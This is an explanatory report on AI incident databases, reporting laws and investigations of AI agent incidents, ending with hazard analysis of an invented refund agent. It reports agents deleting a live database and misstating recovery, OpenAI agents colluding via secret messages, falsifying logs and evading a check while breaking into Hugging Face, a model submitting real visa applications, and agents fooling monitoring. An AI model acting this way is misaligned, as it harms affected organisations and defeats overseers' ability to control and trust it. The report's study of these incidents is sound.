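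The databases also lack figures on how much each AI system is used, so they cannot provide incident rates like the crash rates that can be calculated from Waymo's mileage. For example, the 41 Tesla crashes that Richards and colleagues found among incidents harming users do not show whether Tesla's software is more dangerous than a human driver. Nobody has a figure for the share of AI incidents that the databases capture, either. For comparison, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems.

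A count also depends on what editors treat as one incident. A single entry covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reports did not give enough detail to separate them. The one occasion on which Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light also has its own entry, so it adds as much to the count as the whole investigation.

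Chatbots make this harder because millions of people use the same model. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and gives a harmful answer in one out of a million. That would be 100 harmful answers a day, and after 17 days there would be more of them than all the incidents the database had catalogued by September 2026. Editors could list each answer separately or treat them all as one fault. As a middle course, they have proposed filing repeated failures with the same cause, system and type of harm as "variants" of a known incident. This saves work, but editors need to know the cause to do it properly.

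Some harm may not be visible in any single case. Incident 348 is a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say whether this harmed any one viewer, and the concern is its effect on the whole electorate. The database includes such cases, but its editors consider them the hardest to compare with others.

### Categories that go out of date

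Classification could make the entries easier to search, but only some have been classified. By 2024, people had classified 214 of the more than 750 incidents with CSET's taxonomy and 188 with the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. They also disagreed about how to classify the same incident. CSET reduced the disagreement by refining its definitions and questions, but could not eliminate it.

Incident categories can also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Editors can add categories, but the new figures are then not comparable with the old ones unless the earlier incidents are reclassified. That takes time and may be impossible where the original stories have too little detail. Any change to the categories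 would also alter a Good-Turing estimate based on them.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy has another limit that would be hard to fix by revising it. It is meant to record the technical cause of each incident, but many incidents do not have one. For example, the Kansas plate reader did not malfunction, and an image generator does not malfunction when someone uses it to make a fake nude photograph.

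### Patterns in the record

Richards and colleagues accept that the database is poor at helping engineers avoid technical mistakes, but argue that it is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and governments react to incidents. Members of the public were among those harmed in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some incidents counted more than once. In almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. In 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and most of these involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

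The researchers conclude that knowing who is responsible does not reliably lead to accountability. Incidents in which one known company was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. That is 16 of 48, when about 22 would match their share of the database, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for incidents with unknown developers and deployers, which made up 29% of the incidents with responses, three times their share of the database. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and legislators called for new laws. But editors began to label responses only in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, which may explain part of the difference.

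They also suggest that harmed organisations get a better response than harmed individuals. Microsoft started an official inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation, but published a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. The researchers call the evidence tentative, and there are probably too few official responses to support a firmer conclusion.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Mia Hoffmann of CSET, uses the database to identify six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: a developer builds a system to do harm, somebody misuses an ordinary system, or somebody attacks one. The other three are unintentional: the system fails, the people supervising it fail, or a working system causes harm because of the setting an organisation has placed it in. A fraudster who clones a voice is misusing AI. Green's case involves a system failure, and perhaps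 also a failure of supervision if the urologist did not check the transcript.

Biased data can support a list like this better than a ranking. One well-documented case, even an unusual one, is enough to establish that a mechanism exists. The list can also help an organisation choose precautions, since making a model more accurate does not stop an employee from misusing it. But the database cannot show which of the six an organisation is most likely to encounter, because journalists find some more newsworthy than others.

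### What the law requires companies to report

American companies have no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026). Older laws require disclosure in some cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. Newer laws deal with AI directly, but most apply only once harm has occurred.

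Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report the others.

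It is harder to say when Article 73 starts to apply. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and the rules for these systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the requirements for high-risk systems, but it is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 73 itself. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance to the article in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum produced *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, some time after May 2026. Separate rules cover the most powerful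 general-purpose models, and the Commission issued a reporting form for them in November 2025.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

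- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to injury or death.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to injury or death.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

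New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and an Illinois law use the same definition. An earlier version of the New York law tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The federal government began to act in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on a real government website instead of a practice copy. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). But the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).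 The task force assigned a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a reporting process.

The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they provide channels for reporting both.

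| Rule | Who reports | Near misses covered | Near misses left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | None | All |
| California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | Developers of frontier models | Some deception of the developer | Stolen weights or loss of control without an injury, and large disasters that somebody averted |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Developers training and testing advanced agents, voluntarily | Events that could have led to a control incident | Events caused mainly by an attacker, and events in ordinary use |

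None of these rules would require a bank to report that an employee had stopped an AI system from paying the wrong account, or a clinic to report that a doctor had deleted a drug habit the AI had invented from a transcript. Yet most people encounter AI in organisations like these. The laws concentrate on developers because a dangerous model could affect many people. That is a sensible place to start, but it largely leaves out weaknesses in how an organisation combines a model with its staff and procedures.

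In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that coverage under New York's law depends on the cost and computing power of training a model. They argue that an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in are better guides to risk. They also point out that developers who release a model's weights often cannot see what happens when others run it, so the duty to report would have to extend to more of the companies involved.

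### The break-in below California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already compared the incident with the law. Three of the four categories did not apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The fourth, deception, applied only if every part of its definition was met. The test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI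 or had only used every means available to complete their task. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest part of the definition to prove.

In late August, after the hearing, the evaluation group METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case that deception occurred stronger than it looked in July. But the requirement of higher catastrophic risk still applies, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a break-in at one company meets it.

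Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem in the law. Officials may need a detailed account of an incident to judge whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the developer has to provide that account only if one of these has happened. In practice, the developer therefore makes the first judgement.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is reasonable, since most such incidents have nothing to do with how a model behaves, but it is less convincing for this incident, in which the models carried out the attack themselves. Even OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information,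 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That change would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that deleted its own company's files.

The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

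### Arguments over wider reporting

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers searched their own records and soon found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. This is good evidence for sharing more, because the other developers learned what to look for from one company's report. Without it, they might have kept missing events that were already in their logs.

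GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. In a 2024 CSET paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase pointed out that the United States had no concerted effort to collect and learn from AI incidents. They later argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents, however minor, as well as near misses. One reason to report minor events is that some harms look trivial individually but are serious when added together.

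The obvious objection is that companies would have to write the reports and officials would have to read them. England's health service received about 1.5 million reports a year and could investigate only a small fraction. A rule covering every wrong answer from a chatbot would produce far more. Arnold and Llerena suggest putting most events into periodic summaries and requiring rapid notice only for the most severe. They would also base reporting on how much an event is likely to teach, so that companies could stop reporting a type of event once it was well understood. This would reduce the number of uninformative reports, but somebody would have to decide when a problem was well understood, and that judgment can be wrong, as NASA's was about the shuttle's O-rings.

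Automated monitoring could do only some of the work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors also raise false alarms, which somebody has to check.

Liability is a more difficult objection, because the most useful reports also carry the most legal risk for the company that writes them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help another developer. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and found that few systems both promote learning and hold companies to account. A company that expects a fine has a reason to say little. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different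 groups of aviation workers, in addition to its enforcement work.

GovAI proposes trials of a "safe harbour" to protect companies that report early and candidly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force took a step towards this in November 2026, when it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would not in themselves protect a company from a private lawsuit. Generous protection could make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to obtain compensation, since they may need the reported information.

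Reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena would therefore also set minimum standards for the assessments. Deadlines that start only when a company discovers an incident have a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September, and the police heard in early October. A company could meet a 15-day deadline counted from discovery and still leave the people affected uninformed for months.

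Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A full report might reveal how a model works or describe a software flaw that attackers could use. Confidential reporting to a government agency avoids some of these risks, but it keeps the information from outside experts, who asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in. It can also keep the information from other officials, since some state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even with the federal government.

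Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. If he is right, developers could have built secure test environments by applying what was already on record, without more incident reports. The FAA was in a similar position before the crash of Flight 514. Thallam still suggests that Congress could create a reporting system, and one benefit might be showing which companies were not following the standards.

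GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations into why sufficiently serious incidents and near misses happened, followed by checks that the developer has fixed the problem. The EU's rules do not require an outside investigation. OpenAI allowed one into the Hugging Face break-in but limited it to 18 days of activity, even though the company had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A report under California's law would have revealed even less, because the law requires little more than the date and a short summary.

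## AI agents in companies, 2025 and 2026: outages, unintended actions and disputed causes

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database, change a website or submit a form without anyone's approval. When this goes wrong, people disagree about whether the cause was the agent or the access the company gave it. Reporting laws cover few such events in ordinary companies, so most public information comes from customers who complained, employees who talked to journalists and suppliers who defended their products.

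### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's customers describe the software they want, and AI writes the code. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent 11 times in capital letters. But the warnings were only chat messages, and Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze. Replit also kept test and live data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realised, so commands that would have wiped a test copy wiped the real records.

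The agent then wrote that Lemkin could not restore an earlier version, but he tried and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the restore feature.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, its explanation was that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its earlier output that has little to do with how it produced that output. SaaStr described the agent's false statement about restoring the data as deception, but added that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the statement may just have been a mistake.

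Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Within days the company announced separate databases for testing and live use, and a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the test database automatically. This limits the damage when the agent fails to follow instructions, but does not make it better at following them. SaaStr noted that customers still could not enforce a code freeze.

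The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a software-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". The loss was not permanent, so anyone using the monitor to study how often companies recover from such events would wrongly count this case as unrecovered.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one region in mainland China. Cost Explorer is the tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. Two months later the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's account, as summarised by GeekWire, relied on four people familiar with the matter and put the interruption at 13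 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with manual work. It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and said no customer had enquired about it. It also described the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage as "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

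The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Kiro chose to delete a live system, and its permissions allowed it to. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion. If Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair, the permissions would have remained a latent condition. In the Replit case too, the agent issued a destructive command and the shared database let it reach live data.

The underlying disagreement is about whether an agent is more likely than a person to make such a choice. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but this does not show how likely an engineer was to do so. Amazon could compare how often people and agents with this level of access have deleted live systems per repair. If agents do it more often, permissions that are safe for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent. If they do not, Amazon's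 explanation is the more useful one.

Amazon also had a bigger outage, which it attributed to a bug in its ordinary automation software. That outage lasted 15 hours in October 2025 and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The phrase "user error" places responsibility on an engineer, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Yet managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use the tool every week, and AWS did not require a second person to approve such changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator. Amazon later made peer review mandatory, which is a sensible precaution whichever explanation is right.

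The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the interruption to a malfunction and to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, although engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, according to the Financial Times. The entry mentions Amazon's competing explanation, but someone counting malfunctions by category would not see it.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. They may have removed it because it was unsupported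 or because it was embarrassing. In either case, someone reading only the final version would not know that anyone had suspected a pattern.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI", and the page was wrong before any AI tool used it. But an engineer who opens an old page may notice its date, which an AI tool's confident answer may leave out. Pilots had a comparable problem in the 1970s with an instruction that the FAA had deleted from its manual without marking the change.

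### A week of outages with no common cause

In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency within about a week. The FAA's failure grounded aircraft for hours. The White House said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by criminals (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Several seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade and said that AI was not the cause.

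Unrelated events can fall close together by chance. If large outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, any given week would have only about a 0.4% chance of five or more, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17%. Judging whether the November cluster was unusual would require knowing how often outages of that size normally occur, and defining "that size" without looking at the cluster first.

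AI may still have played an indirect part. AI tools have been finding many new security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them, but a patch can itself break something. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching of this kind. If organisations everywhere are installing more patches in less time, the total number of outages can rise even though each has its own local cause. "No link" would then be true of the individual failures but would leave out the pressure to patch quickly that contributed to some of them.

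This resembles the drift towards the limit of safety that Rasmussen described. Slowing down is also risky, because an unpatched flaw may let an attacker in. To measure the effect, researchers would need the number of patches organisations installed, how quickly they tested them and how many failed. An AI incident database is a poor source for this, because the AI system worked as intended when it found a flaw, and the outage happened later in somebody else's software.

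### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. It intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

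The trouble started with ordinary faults, such as tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. The agents' messages and reasoning also refer to a check on how they had reached their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI never used that check. Much of the agents' joint effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into getting around it. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

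The investigators had far more information than the NTSB had about Flight 514, including the written reasoning of individual agents, but they could not read it all. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. They first thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

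OpenAI's data left out a small part of the agents' communication and activity. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained passages an agent had falsified, though only on a small scale. The investigators could not explain why a large number of agents stopped early on 12 July. They also could not establish where the behaviour had come from, because earlier incidents during training were outside their remit. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and check training data for similar behaviour so that they can search properly for root causes.

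METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says that any other important removals are noted in the text. The investigators also admit considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh that risk.

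An Anthropic model submitted 20 real visa applications when its task was only to fill in a practice copy of the form. The copy failed to load, and the model used the real government website instead. These few facts are compatible with several possible causes.

### Finding out why an agent acted

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error and distinguishes three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how a developer built the agent, and stay the same wherever people use it. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to observe something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. "Cognitive" here describes the agent's visible behaviour and does not imply that it thinks as people do.

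Changes that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made a model excessively flattering. The company thought that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused this.

The table applies the framework to the visa applications. The questions are possibilities to investigate, not findings.

| Kind of cause | Questions about the visa applications | Records that could answer them |
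|---|---|---|
| System factors | Did training reward finishing a form more than stopping to report a problem? Did the software around the model check which website it was using? | The developer's standing instructions, logs from the surrounding software, training documentation and a list of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | Did the task tell the model to use only the practice copy? Why could its browser reach the real site? What appeared when the copy failed to load? | The task instructions, the web pages the model received, its permissions and any error messages |
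| Cognitive errors | Did the model treat the real site as another practice copy? Or did its reasoning identify the site as real before it submitted the forms? | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning and actions, and the time and session number of each application, would help in investigating all three kinds of cause. Anthropic might need a limit on repeated actions if one session submitted all 20 applications. If they came from 20 separate sessions, the same fault probably affected every session, as with the three Waymo cars in one construction closure.

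Anthropic could prevent a repeat in its tests by blocking the model's access to real websites, without answering most of these questions. A travel agency whose agent applies for customers' visas cannot do this, because the agent has to reach the real site. The agency would need to know whether the model can distinguish a rehearsal from a real submission, and whether it stops when something unexpected happens.

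Public information is seldom this detailed. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Researchers had shown that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as an attacker's or had recognised them and followed them anyway, so they could not judge whether the fix would stop similar attacks.

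Even complete logs may not show why a model acted as it did, because its written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an action. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to cheat without writing about it. Logs also contain private information, so companies delete them. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. A customer who discovered a problem after two months might find no record of it.

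The framework also barely covers management. Amazon's target for using its AI tools and its lack of peer review do not fit easily under any of the three headings, although SOTEC has categories for both. An investigator who used only the agent framework could explain Kiro's decision in detail without asking why the engineers had left it to work alone.

Someone also has to notice an incident before anyone can analyse it. In the study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied on its monitors alone could have missed those incidents or learned of them later. The share may differ for agents, and it excludes incidents that neither people nor software noticed. A June progress report by METR (2026) found that AI companies' monitoring of agents caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that agents could disable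 or fool the monitoring.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General AI incident databases rarely record what tools an agent had or what triggered its actions. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue designed to record both. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 possible entries. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a link to a source and a quotation from it.

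The registry separates events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible. The Replit deletion is listed as a harmful event. EchoLeak is listed as a demonstration, because nobody has documented that it harmed a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent or other system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
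| Researchers reported a flaw to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers published a demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The registry contains few near misses. Only five of the 92 failures without an attacker ended without harm (second row). Agents surely make many more harmless mistakes than that, but an employee who stops one has little reason to publish it. United's pilots could report their near miss to a programme set up to collect such reports, while most companies that use agents have nothing similar.

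The totals mostly reflect who publishes reports. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. One security researcher's website is the main source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved actual harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share to 31%, and excluding all records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will cause harm, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed.

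Managers also cannot tell from these records whether requiring human approval prevents harm, though it may well do so. In the same group of 336, harm occurred in 8% of the records on agents that had to ask for approval and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But nearly all the records on agents that needed approval come from researchers reporting flaws, who seldom harm anyone. Only two describe an attack or failure in real use, and both involved harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for differences in how events became public, the figures were 41% for agents that needed approval and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

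The registry cannot settle arguments like the one between Amazon and the Financial Times either. All 487 records list the agent's level of access to its tools as "unknown". In 390 records, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. In 113 records, almost a quarter, the researchers marked it as debatable whether the agent itself had acted, or somebody had attacked it or followed its advice.

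One person assigned or approved the original labels. A second checked them all but could see the first person's choices, so their agreement shows little about how independent readers would classify the events. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. Their most useful finding, which does not depend on exact counts, is that InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, covers only cases in which an attacker plants instructions. An agent could therefore pass every test and still delete a database that nobody had asked it to touch.

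### What was public beforehand

The AWS interruption had the closest precedent. Five months earlier, newspapers had reported that Replit's agent had deleted live data because it had access to that data. A few days after those reports, Vanlightly described how Google's Gemini agent had deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Replit had also published its remedies. Amazon already had enough information to see that an agent with broad access to a live system might delete it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

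There was less warning of the Replit deletion. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then forgot about it. The agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. This showed that an agent could go well beyond its task, but it did not involve databases or code freezes. A better warning was that Replit's product kept test data and live data in the same database. Programmers routinely separate the two, and Replit knew that its product did not. Its customer did not know, but he could have been told without any incident report.

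Organisations knew long before the November outages that updates can break working systems. According to a headline on Fortune's *Outage* page, the FAA had more specific information: it knew that 51 of its 138 systems were unsustainable. A list of such systems can help an agency decide what to replace first, but it does not show which system will fail next.

Similar behaviour by AI agents had been reported before the Hugging Face break-in, but not on the same scale. Ezell and colleagues had cited a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat. METR's June report found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Neither source described hundreds of agents working together against another company. OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, but these were not public.

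By the time Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Hugging Face case had already shown that a test could affect real systems. But the model may have submitted the forms well before the disclosure, perhaps too early for Anthropic to have learned from that case. The company took more than two months to notice the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police.

In three of these events the agents had met an obstacle, which a list of damaged systems would not show. Replit's agent got empty results from a database, if its own explanation is right. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and Anthropic's model had a form that would not load. This pattern was found after the fact in a few publicised cases, and agents presumably meet obstacles every day and stop or find a harmless way round them. Still, together with METR's June finding, it was enough to suggest asking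 of any agent what it can reach if the intended route fails. Anthropic's model could reach a real government website, and someone could have found that out without an earlier incident involving visas.

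## Looking for hazards before there is a record

A company that gives an AI agent a new job has no incidents from that job to study, but it can still work out how the job might go wrong. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, for this purpose. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe four steps in *STPA Handbook*. An analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and asks why anyone or anything might give them.

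### An agent that approves refunds

In an invented example, a wholesale marketplace charges its suppliers for storage and delivery. Suppliers who think they have paid too much send a claim with the invoice attached, and a clerk checks it. The company now wants an AI agent to compare each claim with the invoice and the ledger of past payments, then approve or refuse a refund. Payment software would pay the approved refunds. A finance manager would write the agent's instructions and get a report every Friday with the total refunded.

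The analysis starts with losses, which can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The company does not want to lose money, and its suppliers do not want to go without money it owes them. If the finance department alone listed the losses, it might leave out the suppliers' loss, and the later steps would not cover refunds that the agent wrongly refuses.

The Dutch authorities made a much worse omission of this kind in the childcare benefits scandal, which affected more than 26,000 families. Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that their understanding of the process should have included how a false accusation would affect a family's finances and health. They could then have set limits on how the system treated people and provided a proper way to contest its decisions.

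In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. One hazard in the example is that the agent has approved a payment to someone the company does not owe. Whether the company loses the money depends partly on whether the recipient sends it back, which the company cannot control. Another hazard is that a valid claim is still unpaid after 30 days. The delay might leave a supplier unable to pay its staff if it has no savings, though a supplier with savings might hardly notice.

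Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, and leaving their causes for later. An analyst who lists "the agent misreads an invoice" as a hazard may stop looking for other ways the company could pay the wrong person. Each hazard also gives the company a rule to enforce. For example, the company must not approve payments it does not owe, and if it does, somebody must find out in time to recover the money.

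The analyst then draws the control structure, with commands running down the page and information running up. The manager is at the top and can change the agent's instructions or suspend it. The agent is in the middle and can approve or refuse a refund. The payment software is at the bottom. Its payments appear in the ledger overnight, the agent reads the ledger, and the manager reads the Friday report. The drawing alone can reveal a weakness. Here, the manager can suspend the agent, but the only information that might prompt a suspension is a single number that arrives once a week.

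Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe, and say that no others are possible. The table applies the four to the agent's command to approve a refund.

| What goes wrong with the command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A valid claim arrives and the agent does not approve it within 30 days | Valid claim unpaid |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The agent approves a claim that it has already approved | Payment not owed |
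| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent approves a refund before anyone has checked the supplier's new bank details | Payment not owed |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The agent sets up a monthly refund and leaves it running after the overcharging ends | Payment not owed |

Each example includes a situation, because approving refunds is the agent's job and is only dangerous some of the time.

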